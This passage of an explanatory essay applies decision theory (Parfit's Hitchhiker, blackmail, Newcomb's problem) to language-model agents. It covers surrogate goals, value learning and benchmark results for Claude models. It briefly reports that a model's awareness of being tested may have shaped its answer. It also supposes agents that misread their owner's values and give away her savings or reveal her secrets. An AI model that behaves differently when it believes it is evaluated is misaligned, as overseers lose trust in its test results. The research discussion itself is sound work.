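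This arrangement breaks down if the programs differ by a single space. A more robust program cooperates immediately 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and does whatever it does. When two such programs are paired, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of them cooperates immediately, which takes about 20 steps on average. Every program in the chain then cooperates too. Someone who submitted a program that always cheats would earn an average of $220 against this program, instead of $400.

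A program hitchhiker has an easier task, because the driver's program can run it and see what it does in town. Its owner chooses the program before the driver reads it, so even a selfish owner who follows CDT should choose one that pays. One line telling the program to pay is enough, without guilt or an unusual decision theory. If the program could also read the driver's code, it could save the owner money by refusing to pay drivers who would have rescued anyone.

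Nobody can work out a modern language model's choices from its code in this way. Other agents have to test it, or judge it by how much it resembles something they know. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) argues that signals of similarity can induce language models to cooperate. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to questions about Newcomb-like problems. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time.

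The two explanations for why the hitchhiker pays could also explain why a model cooperates with a similar one. It might expect the other model to choose as it does, or it might prefer models like itself. An experimenter could tell these apart by letting the model help a similar one that has no decision left to make. A model that cooperates only because it expects matching choices would have no reason to help.

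### A value that draws threats away from the owner

The builder can also add a value that leaves the agent's decision about a threat unchanged but makes the threat less harmful to the owner. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues call such a value a surrogate goal in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). Their example is an agent that cares about stopping people from burning money. Someone who would have threatened to spend money on hurting the owner can threaten to burn it instead.

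In the blackmail example, suppose the agent considers burning a certain sum of money as bad as the harm of 9 to its owner. It would pay the same amount to prevent either, so the threatener gains nothing by threatening the harm rather than the burning. If the agent gives in, the owner loses what she would have lost anyway. If it refuses and the threatener burns the money, she loses nothing instead of 9.

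The agent must care about the two threats equally. If it treats the burning as a loss of only 5, the threatener will threaten the owner instead, because that gets him more. If it treats the burning as a loss of 12, it may hand over 11 of the owner's money to prevent something that wouldn't have hurt her. As with other added values, the builder also has to stop the agent from spending the owner's savings to keep strangers from burning banknotes.

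Oesterheld and colleagues tried four methods of giving this goal to agents based on language models, using prompting, fine-tuning (further training of the model) and scaffolding (additional software around it). The agents were supposed to react to threats of burning money exactly as they would to ordinary threats. Scaffolding worked best and simple prompting did worse than fine-tuning, so telling an agent what to value was an unreliable way to give it a value of exactly the right strength. A builder who prefers added values would have to get that strength right.

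### Learning from people who pay

So far the owner's payoffs have been known. A system that learns them by watching her has to work out why she pays, but the theorem about planners and rewards shows that it can't do this from her behaviour alone.

Suppose an agent that acts for a woman sees her hand $1,000 to a driver. If it concludes that she values a stranger's dollar more than her own, it may start giving away her savings. If it concludes that she is selfish and follows FDT, it will break her promises whenever the other person would have helped anyway, which would horrify her if she in fact hates breaking her word.

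The mistake can be worse when she refuses to pay. Suppose a blackmailer demands 1, she refuses, and he reveals her secret, causing her a loss of 9. A system that assumes she follows CDT and has no pride must conclude that exposure harms her by less than 1, when she was actually following a policy of refusing threats. It might then reveal another of her secrets to save her an expense of 2.

A builder who knows the stated payoffs can use whichever design earns more, even if people pay for some other reason. But a system that serves a real person has to consider her reasons, because if she values honesty, it should keep her promises even when that loses her money. Its builder should have it ask her about her reasons, or at least observe what she does when nobody could have predicted her choice.

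### What language models choose

Researchers have begun to test the decision theories of language models, mainly with written questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about agents that face accurate predictions of their behaviour or deal with near copies of themselves. It has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about which choices a model favours. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 right. Random guessing would get 40%, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

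A model can know what a theory recommends without following it. In 2024, Oesterheld and other researchers published an earlier dataset of such questions and found that models that understood decision theory better also tended to favour EDT's answers over CDT's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in the company's recent models, which also agreed with EDT more when they did more computation before answering.

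EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the questions, so a model that leans towards FDT could also score high for EDT. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 had explicitly considered FDT or a related theory. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose FDT's answer ten times. These counts rely on the model's view of what FDT recommends, because no expert had labelled the questions for FDT.

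One of those questions was XOR Blackmail. A perfect predictor sends you a letter only if either there is no scandal and you will pay, or there is a scandal and you won't. Paying costs $100 million and a scandal costs $150 million. An EDT agent that has received the letter pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because whether there is a scandal doesn't depend on whether they pay. Mythos 5 refused, but it also recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and worked out the expected answer, so it may have been recalling the paper's answer. Anthropic adds that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice.

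None of this shows whether a model would pay the driver. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong post about an earlier Claude model, people who built the dataset say that only a few of its questions resemble Parfit's Hitchhiker, XOR Blackmail or counterfactual mugging. They looked at 17 questions on which that model hadn't fully agreed with EDT. EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them, and only two clearly test the difference that matters in town, where an EDT agent treats the rescue as settled and an FDT agent doesn't. The team tentatively plans to add more such questions. A search found no separate score for hitchhiker questions.

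In one sample question from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Alice is about to face the transparent boxes, and the model has to say whether she should buy and wear a sleep mask. The mask serves the same purpose as the blindfold that an EDT hitchhiker would pay for. The paper uses the question to compare models, but its description of the test gives no separate results for it.

People have informally tested language models on Newcomb's problem itself. In *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing*, from 2025, every model tested took one box, though none mentioned FDT or UDT. A commenter suspected that they had learned the answer from LessWrong, because some called the predictor Omega, which few philosophers would do. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the test with models from early 2026 and again found that they took one box. These models might still take both boxes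 if they could see the money, as an EDT agent would. A model also loses nothing by recommending one box in writing, whereas the hitchhiker has to pay $1,000.

Whichever design a builder chooses, later training could undo it. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, may push models towards CDT. Suppose a developer trains a model by having its copies play each other for the restaurant payoffs, and half of them cooperate. The cooperators earn $200 on average and the cheats earn $400. If training reinforces whatever earned more than average, the model will cheat more and more often, until every copy cheats and earns $200. Training would weaken a dislike of cheating as readily as a tendency to reason like an FDT agent. The developer could avoid this by rewarding all the copies for their combined earnings, which are highest when they all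 cooperate.
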